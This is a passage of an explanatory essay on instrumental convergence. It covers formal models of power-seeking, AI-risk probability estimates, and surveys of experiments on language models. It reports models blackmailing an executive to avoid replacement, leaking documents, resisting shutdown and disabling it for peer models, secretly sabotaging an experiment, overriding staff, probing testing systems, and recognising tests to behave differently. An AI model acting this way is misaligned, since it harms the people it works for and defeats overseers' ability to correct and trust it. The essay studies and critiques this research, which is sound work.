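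- She is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any one of nine others, today's prize is the best only 1 time in 10.

The bias towards options that leave more choices later resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow warns that it is not a bias towards staying alive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with playing, so if she tends to choose a plan at the start and stick to it, she will probably play, despite a 1 in 6 chance of dying each round.

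Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another. And an outcome can be more likely than another but still very unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome.

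Gallow's assumption that the numbers are independent is the easiest part of his argument to attack. An agent that likes a world with 100 paperclips will usually like one with 101 at least as much, but in his model you can't infer its attitude to the second from its attitude to the first. If desires mostly take the form of wanting more of something, a factory or a fortune will help satisfy many of them. Replying to a critic online, Gallow said that his way of sampling desires was the right thing to object to, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. He also admitted that two of the biases he describes conflict over plans for seeking power. There may be more such plans, which favors them, but they leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he had no idea which effect would be larger.

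### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney also studies agents with random goals, but he finds more support for instrumental convergence. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He defines "wider" in four ways and works out how each kind of widening affects an agent whose utility function is random, with no outcome favored in advance and no possible function ruled out.

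| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker position offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it than the weaker one |
| An improvement on the weaker position in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Everything the weaker position offers and more, after relabelling outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| An improvement in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | Is more likely to choose it than the weaker one |

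Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and juice. Agents that like juice best go to the second café. The others don't mind which café they go to, so half of them end up at the second by chance. If each drink is equally likely to be an agent's favorite, the second café gets two thirds of the agents.

Suppose instead that both cafés serve all three drinks but sometimes mix up orders. One gets an order right 60% of the time and the other 90%, with mistakes split equally between the other two drinks. The more accurate café is an improvement in every direction, so every agent with any preference among the drinks chooses it.

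Gallow objects that it is easy but uninteresting to show that power is useful when an agent gives up nothing to get it, since birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney answers that his results also have consequences when gaining power requires giving something up. Whatever its goals, an agent that would gain an improvement in every direction would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

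He also thinks they partly vindicate Bostrom on survival. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which has much the same effect as being destroyed, so survival keeps that option and adds others. Gallow gets a different result because he lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. If she would rather not interrupt her calculation of pi to defend herself, then surviving by defending herself means losing something the alternative offers, which is calculating without that interruption.

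Tarsney admits that real choices rarely offer power without giving something up. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will do. A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

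Suppose one option rules out a disaster and gives a particular good outcome a probability of 1/3, while another raises that probability to 1/2 but leaves a 1/6 chance of the disaster. An agent that is easy to please, valuing the disaster at 0 and everything else at 1, should choose the first option, because its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing only the good outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, should choose the second, because its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Neither option simply offers more power, and we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing how easy it is to please.

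This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning it could bring about any outcome it likes with near certainty. Both of those agents would want that, so Tarsney finds convergence more predictive in such cases. Convergence may be of little use for predicting what systems do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet private life. Some agents would not seek even near-absolute power, because they may already expect to get nearly everything they want, or may have to give up too much in the attempt.

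Tarsney's results do not show that an agent would seek power at other people's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents have a reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney also leaves out agents that have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so random agents might still lean towards power on balance. But developers who train systems to accept limits are trying to make the dislike much more likely, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

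Gallow thinks a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent would be to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating this would require good reasons for assuming a particular distribution of goals, and he thinks finding out what desires AI systems are likely to have will take careful empirical work.

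## What present-day language models show

People cite today's AI models as evidence both for and against instrumental convergence. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may conclude that the thesis is false because the chatbot has never tried to gain power, while others may take a report that a model sabotaged its own shutdown in a test as proof of the thesis.

Neither conclusion follows. Bostrom's claim is about agents whose goals extend into the future, in situations where the benefits of pursuing survival and resources outweigh the drawbacks and nothing else the agent values rules out pursuing them. A chatbot that suggests a pasta recipe and stops has no use for power, so its restraint is hardly a test of the claim. One model's behavior in one experiment is weak evidence about a wide range of goals and situations, especially if researchers designed the experiment to produce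 that behavior.

Supporters often tell the chatbot user that the thesis is only about future systems. This reply gets weaker as models do longer work on their own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the length of task AI systems can pursue on their own doubles every seven months, which would make it about eleven times as long after two years. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions an AI agent that runs a shop in an office, and describes a real incident in which the maintainer of a software library rejected an agent's contribution and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Agents like these have tasks, tools and time to work, so their behavior is relevant evidence.

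### Models facing replacement

Many of the headlines come from *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an assistant that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers also told the model to promote American interests, which the company no longer wanted to do. They wrote the emails to suggest that honest persuasion would fail, then counted how often the model tried blackmail.

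In another version, the model was in no danger, but a rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential documents. The table gives results for six of the models, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, when the successor has different goals | Blackmail, when the successor has the same goals | Leaking documents, with no threat to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
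| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

Without a threat or a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked documents, once in 100 runs. The threats and conflicts therefore caused the behavior.

If models resist replacement for instrumental reasons, they should mostly resist successors with different goals. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4 does not fit it well. When researchers gave it no particular goal to promote, it still used blackmail 86% of the time to avoid being replaced by a successor with the same goals. Some models wrote that they doubted the successor really had the same goals, which is instrumental reasoning. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, as if survival mattered for its own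 sake. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

The leaks are not clear examples of instrumental convergence either. The researchers told the models that leaking would not protect them or give them more influence, so a model that leaked was serving its goal directly instead of first gaining power. When Claude Opus 4 was given eight different goals in turn, it leaked documents 84% of the time when its goal was individual autonomy but only 2% of the time when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Leaking would have served either goal, so usefulness alone does not explain when the model leaked.

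Direct instructions made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

These figures do not show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they deliberately removed the easy alternatives. They knew of no such case in a real deployment. The results do refute the claim that a model trained to be helpful and harmless would never blackmail anyone.

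### A part learned from stories

Anthropic researchers later investigated why Claude had behaved this way (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but now mostly blame gaps in the training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think that when Claude was given an email account and faced a crisis, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters usually do in stories.

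Two findings support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the blackmail rate, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of such stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the rate from 65% to 19%.

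If this is right, the experiment is better evidence of what was in the models' training data than of what intelligent agents have reason to do. The two explanations can overlap, since characters in stories usually use blackmail because it works, and a model could learn that reasoning along with the plot. But if a model is imitating stories, training it on stories whose characters behave better should improve its behavior, as it did for these models.

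The researchers also trained a model on thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, all with good endings, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses so that the assistant explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though they looked nothing like the test.

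Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmails anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A model can therefore score near zero on a well-known test because it was trained on similar scenarios.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research ran a simpler test in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later published version, in which researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

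OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. They built a similar test for the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives these results:

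| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in your answers | 100% |

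The researchers counted any delay in complying as a failure, including looking around the computer first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clearer instructions. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive but shows that unclear instructions can lead to accidents. They did not report results for Grok 4, the model that Palisade had found hardest to stop.

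This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but Bostrom never claimed that machines would have one. A model that avoids shutdown while it has math to finish, and accepts it afterwards, behaves like Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

A commenter made a similar point below the DeepMind post. The commenter thought the models recognized that staying on would help them finish, but gave explicit instructions more weight once they had them. The commenter expected the incentive to stay on to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied and distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just received. In the general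 kind, training leaves the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow kind explained all the results. The commenter answered that the general kind is only the narrow reasoning applied to more tasks.

The researcher is right that the test shows no general tendency, and the commenter is right that Bostrom's thesis needs only the narrow reasoning, repeated across many goals. They disagree about whether models will repeat it in situations with higher stakes, which a test with math problems can't settle.

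Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that Palisade's results give much support to the claim that they would resist when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the test, and it was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's researchers eliminated resistance in the models they tried by making the instructions clearer still. He adds that the other twelve models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

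### Seventy-six written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 scenarios that test for six categories of behavior, such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. The tested model responds to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behavior.

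Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to track OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. The judge found the behavior in 25% of responses after the model had learned from example answers. The rate rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for answers a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. It fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36% after training on examples to 22% at the end of reinforcement learning.

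These results count against the simple view that reinforcement learning always makes models seek power. They are weaker evidence about training on long, real-world tasks, because rewarding a model for correct sums does little to encourage it to gather resources. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 75% of responses when the first had flagged 25%, and on 88% when the first had flagged 12%. These agreement figures would be the same if the second judge had flagged nothing. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates.

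A sentence or two in the prompt can change the results far more than this training did. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short instructions to the end of each scenario. One told the model to prioritize finishing its objective and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. A version of Qwen3 showed the behavior in 81.69% of responses with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second.

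Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence that more capable models need not be harder to control. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones showed slightly less of the behavior when told to avoid it, although Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. But every version of the experiment added an instruction, so it does not show what the models do by default. The first instruction nearly asks for the behavior, so a model that shows it may only be doing as it is told. The same responsiveness also helps people who want a model to misbehave, particularly if they can retrain it because its developer has published its weights.

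InstrumentalEval measures what models write about imaginary situations. A high score shows that a model can produce instrumental reasoning, and a low score shows that it usually doesn't. Neither shows what the model would do with a real server and a real off switch.

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about such results faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

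Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. They object that many claims rest on striking anecdotes, that studies often lack control conditions, and that nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without good reason. A model that plays a blackmailer in a story is like an actor who plays a gangster, whose performance does not predict how he behaves off stage.

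One proposed test for accounts of models resisting shutdown is to give a model a similar conflict without the threat. Researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. Nobody would consider it dangerous for wavering between the two, but a model that wavers between finishing its math and shutting down may be doing the same thing. Comparing the two cases would show whether the model responds to the threat of shutdown or only to conflicting instructions.

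These criticisms don't apply equally to every study, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. The blackmail experiment had a control condition, and its results changed greatly when the researchers removed the threat. The criticism that its story was contrived is stronger, and Anthropic largely concedes it. But a model that is only playing a role can still send real emails if it has a real email account. If it will play a blackmailer whenever its situation resembles a thriller, it can harm the people it blackmails whether or not it intends to.

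Summerfield and colleagues also overstate the thesis they criticize. They describe instrumental convergence as the claim that a model can best satisfy *whatever* objective it has by gathering power and resources. A model that could better satisfy its objective without gathering power would refute their version, but not Bostrom's.

### Rates in 2026 and the suspicion of being tested

Newer studies test models on more realistic work. Lynch and colleagues placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory, where each worked on an experiment it had already objected to because the experiment might affect the welfare of AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one of its 20. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs.

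Many models intervened openly instead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. These models overrode people to protect something they had described as valuable, not to gather resources or survive. Developers are right to worry about such overrides. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

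Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which models protected other models from shutdown, in one case disabling the shutdown mechanism for a model they had worked well with. The article also reports a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving behavior almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Companies rarely stress this in practice, but Song, one of the researchers on the shutdown study, said her team's prompts had not stressed it either.

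One of the less contrived examples arose by accident. UK AISI reports that a model, given a hacking test that a mistake had made impossible to solve, tried to get into the institute's own testing systems by running code on an outside service. Nobody had threatened the model or told it that it would be replaced. It sought access to help it finish the task, which is instrumental reasoning on a small scale.

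Models often identify tests as tests, which makes all these rates harder to interpret. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize one. If it recognizes each run by chance, independently of the others, it has only about a 1% probability of behaving well in 20 runs in a row (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01), so 20 clean runs would be reassuring. But if something in the scenario always reveals that it is a test, the model will behave well in all 20 runs, and the results will not show how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers therefore learn more from running many different scenarios than from repeating one many times.

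Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly undermined the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made little visible difference. Anthropic found a much larger difference in 2025, when it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. This suggests that some tests underestimate bad behavior, although a model's stated opinion may not reflect what determined its actions.

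### Comparing outcomes or following habits

A dispute in 2026 concerns how language models choose what to do. Amodei had complained that pessimists assume an AI will pursue its goal in a clean, consequentialist way. Some of his defenders illustrated the alternative by comparing two imaginary programming agents. One looks for the action that would most increase the chance that the software gets written, and it identifies taking over the world as a candidate. Training has shaped the other to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, but it goes back to writing code, much as a person might dismiss a clever argument for becoming a dictator.

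If language models are like the second agent, instrumental convergence could be true of consequentialist agents and still predict little about these models. They would seek power only if training had shaped them to seek it.

Steven Byrnes accepts much of this about current models and is still very pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he starts from the fact that an AI choosing actions at random could never found a company and run it successfully for years. Something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice:

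- The AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that lead to them. Byrnes says that such systems are ruthless unless someone prevents it, because they use any loophole they find. A rule against lying becomes, in effect, a rule against getting caught.
- The AI has learned to predict what a skilled person would do, and does that. It picks up people's restraint along with their skills.

Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and so aren't ruthless. But he argues that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. In his view, either language models will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will, or developers will find a way to make them rely on comparing outcomes. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

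In the comments, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would have invented new sciences, as our ancestors did without teachers, but Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and over the centuries this would replace what they had learned from people. He argues that the method would have to select ideas by their results, or errors would accumulate.

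A commenter replied that human civilization passed the same test without everyone becoming ruthless, because people who compare outcomes also have social instincts. A model that learned to imitate human inventors might keep something like those instincts while making discoveries. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's claim that abilities come mostly from imitation may already be out of date. Byrnes himself calls that claim "not obvious". If it is wrong, current models' good behavior is more reassuring than he suggests, because they would have stayed fairly restrained while learning partly from outcomes.

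Other pessimists think it doesn't matter much how current models work. They argue that even if safer systems exist, someone will eventually build a more powerful system that compares outcomes, because doing so is so effective. This is a claim about what competing developers will do, so experiments on language models can't refute it.

The experiments do not settle which description fits the models of 2025 and 2026. In Anthropic's study, models listed their options, weighed the advantages of each and chose blackmail, which looks like comparing outcomes. But the researchers had prompted them to deliberate, and their written reasoning may not show how they decided. The effect of the invented stories suggests learned habits instead. Models probably do both, as people do when they brake out of habit but compare routes before a long drive.

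### What would count against the thesis

Byrnes says that the good behavior of current language models is "no evidence either way" about the superintelligence he fears. Critics can fairly ask what would count as evidence, since a claim consistent with every possible observation makes no predictions.

Whether a language model's behavior counts against instrumental convergence depends partly on the version of the claim. The behavior can count against the claim that many intelligent agents are *likely to pursue* power, but it can't refute the claim that power would help with many goals.

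Good behavior today can be weak evidence about whether capable models will seek power. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. The first is that capable models will seek power unless someone invents a new way to prevent it, and the second is that ordinary training is enough to prevent it. If the first view implied a 70% chance that the assistants of 2026 would behave well, and the second implied 95%, seeing them behave well should reduce confidence in the first view from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. Confidence would stay the same only if both views had made good behavior equally likely.

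Byrnes expects imitators of people to be restrained, so he can say that restrained language models fit his view, unlike someone who expected language models themselves to turn on their users. Anyone who treated models' blackmail in 2025 tests as strong support for the thesis should also count the later fall in blackmail against it, though less heavily, because developers trained some models on similar scenarios.

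More demanding observations would count for more:

- An agent works for months towards an open-ended goal. It has safe opportunities to gain power that would help, nobody has told it to leave them alone, and it consistently does so. If many agents with different goals behaved like this, it would be strong evidence against the claim that such agents are likely to seek power.
- Harmful power-seeking becomes rarer as models grow more capable and work for longer, even in situations that their developers never trained them for.
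- Models resist a successor with the same goals as often as one with different goals. This would suggest that they resist out of habit or a liking for survival, and not because resistance serves their goals.
- An AI makes discoveries for years, far beyond anything people taught it, without becoming ruthless. This would refute Byrnes's argument directly.

The opposite observations would support the thesis or Byrnes's argument, so both are falsifiable in principle. In practice, they are hard to test because researchers can't safely give a powerful agent a real chance to take over, and a capable agent may recognize a fake one. Records of what agents do in ordinary work avoid part of this problem, since nobody has to stage the opportunity. But they mostly cover situations where an agent had little to gain by seizing power and people could still stop it.

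## Consciousness, malice, tiny probabilities and sudden takeoff

Carlsmith's version of the AI risk argument doesn't require conscious or hateful machines, a negligible probability multiplied by an enormous loss, a computer that redesigns itself overnight, or a system that craves reward. Many people reject the risk argument before they look at any evidence because they think it depends on one of these ideas, which they already disbelieve, though their objection is often close to a better one.

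### Machines without feelings

A navigation app can send thousands of cars down a quiet street without disliking anyone who lives there. It picks a faster route and doesn't account for the residents' sleep. People who worry about AI mostly worry about this kind of harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying it is more probable that an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while pursuing some other goal. It also quotes Bostrom's point that people depend on many local resources, so a machine that used them up could cause our extinction without ill will.

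The argument does not require consciousness. Müller and Cannon quote a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (subjective experience). He adds in an endnote that it seems irrelevant to his concerns whether a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something.

Consciousness does matter for some moral questions. Carlsmith mentions that people might be less pessimistic about losing power to AI systems if those systems had conscious and pleasant lives. Someone who is certain that machines can't be conscious doesn't have this consolation, so the loss should look worse to them.

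Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. The AI would be more dangerous because it would work against the people trying to stop it. It would need to plan to do this, but it wouldn't need to feel anything.

A critic can still doubt that AI systems have goals in the sense the argument requires. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that make and carry out plans, which he calls *agentic planning*. Their workings only have to be close enough to planning that we can predict their behavior by asking what would achieve their objectives. They don't need an explicit utility function, and they don't have to plan all the time.

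By this standard, MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, is an agentic planner, but a thermostat is not.

Carlsmith lists confusion about planning and related concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He thinks the argument might be restated in terms of how trained systems behave in new situations, with less talk of goals, but he finds it strongest when it assumes something like planning. Whether it makes sense to speak of goals may also depend on how a model is used. A model that only writes business plans may have no goal, while a program that uses the same model to run a business for months may behave very much as if it had one.

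### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Another complaint is that the argument multiplies a tiny chance by an infinite loss. This complaint conflates two puzzles. In Pascal's wager, the infinite reward of heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God, however unlikely God is to exist. In Pascal's mugging, the stakes are finite but so large that they outweigh a tiny probability.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of simulated people. The stranger can increase the number of people threatened much faster than the threat becomes less believable, so an agent that strictly multiplied probabilities by stakes would pay. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he presented the case as an unsolved problem and worried that an AI might fall for the trick.

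In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) chance that the mugger can and will do this. The expected return is therefore 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

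Some supporters of work on AI risk invite the comparison with Pascal's mugging. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, criticizes "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes", which imply that the probability hardly matters. Müller and Cannon, who reject the risk argument, also write that discussing such a large risk is justified even if its probability is very small. But Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later at more than 10%. The probabilities in *Pascal's mugging* are far smaller. A reference entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, warns that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes.

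People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, or take steps to prevent them, and nobody accuses them of giving in to Pascal's mugger. Lewis suggests that acting on a risk at least that probable should not draw that accusation either.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* complicates this with another story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger says he can make the coin land on heaven if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a Pascal's mugging because paying will almost certainly make no difference. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety should therefore consider both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely their work is to help.

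The post's author thinks this chance is high enough for AI. One commenter added that the debate is often about what governments should do, and a government has far more influence than one person. Another pointed out that small contributions can add up. Suppose 10,000 people could together reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Each person's share of the reduction would be one in a million, about the size of the risks people insure against. This argument still needs evidence that their work would reduce the risk at all.

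### Where the percentages come from

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research organization, carried out in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each was assigned at random one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

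- How likely is it that AI advances will cause this? The median answer was 5%.
- How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause this? The median was 10%.
- How likely is it that AI advances will cause this within 100 years? The median was 5%.

The outcome in the second question is a special case of the outcome in the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording may have influenced them. In the first group 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and in the second 51% did. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to double the median.

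Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

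The assumption Dietterich complains about appears in a separate question on the overall effects of advanced AI, but not in the three extinction questions. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers are probably not reliable forecasts. She thinks they are still useful because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

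Only 15% of those invited responded, and worried people might also have been more likely to do so. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It also supports Dietterich, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same figure as everyone else.

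People may also say "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would probably write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%.

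Other groups have given very different estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a panel of AI experts expected under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of a Harvard audience.

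| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
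| Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

These groups estimated different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference between its answers and the researchers'. But even the superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 260, is roughly 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

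Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in his own figure. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, and he has a general sense that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

Carlsmith's method of multiplying the premises' probabilities could also distort the result. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and the effect of this hesitation grows with the number of premises. Someone who never went above 90% could give a six-premise argument a probability of at most 0.9^6, or about 53%, however good the evidence was. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a limited check, since he was already used to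 thinking about the original six.

Readers therefore have good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but that doesn't justify replacing them with a figure close to zero. Carlsmith likewise argues that the difficulty of predicting when advanced AI will arrive is not a reason to assign its arrival a very low probability.

### A machine that improves itself overnight

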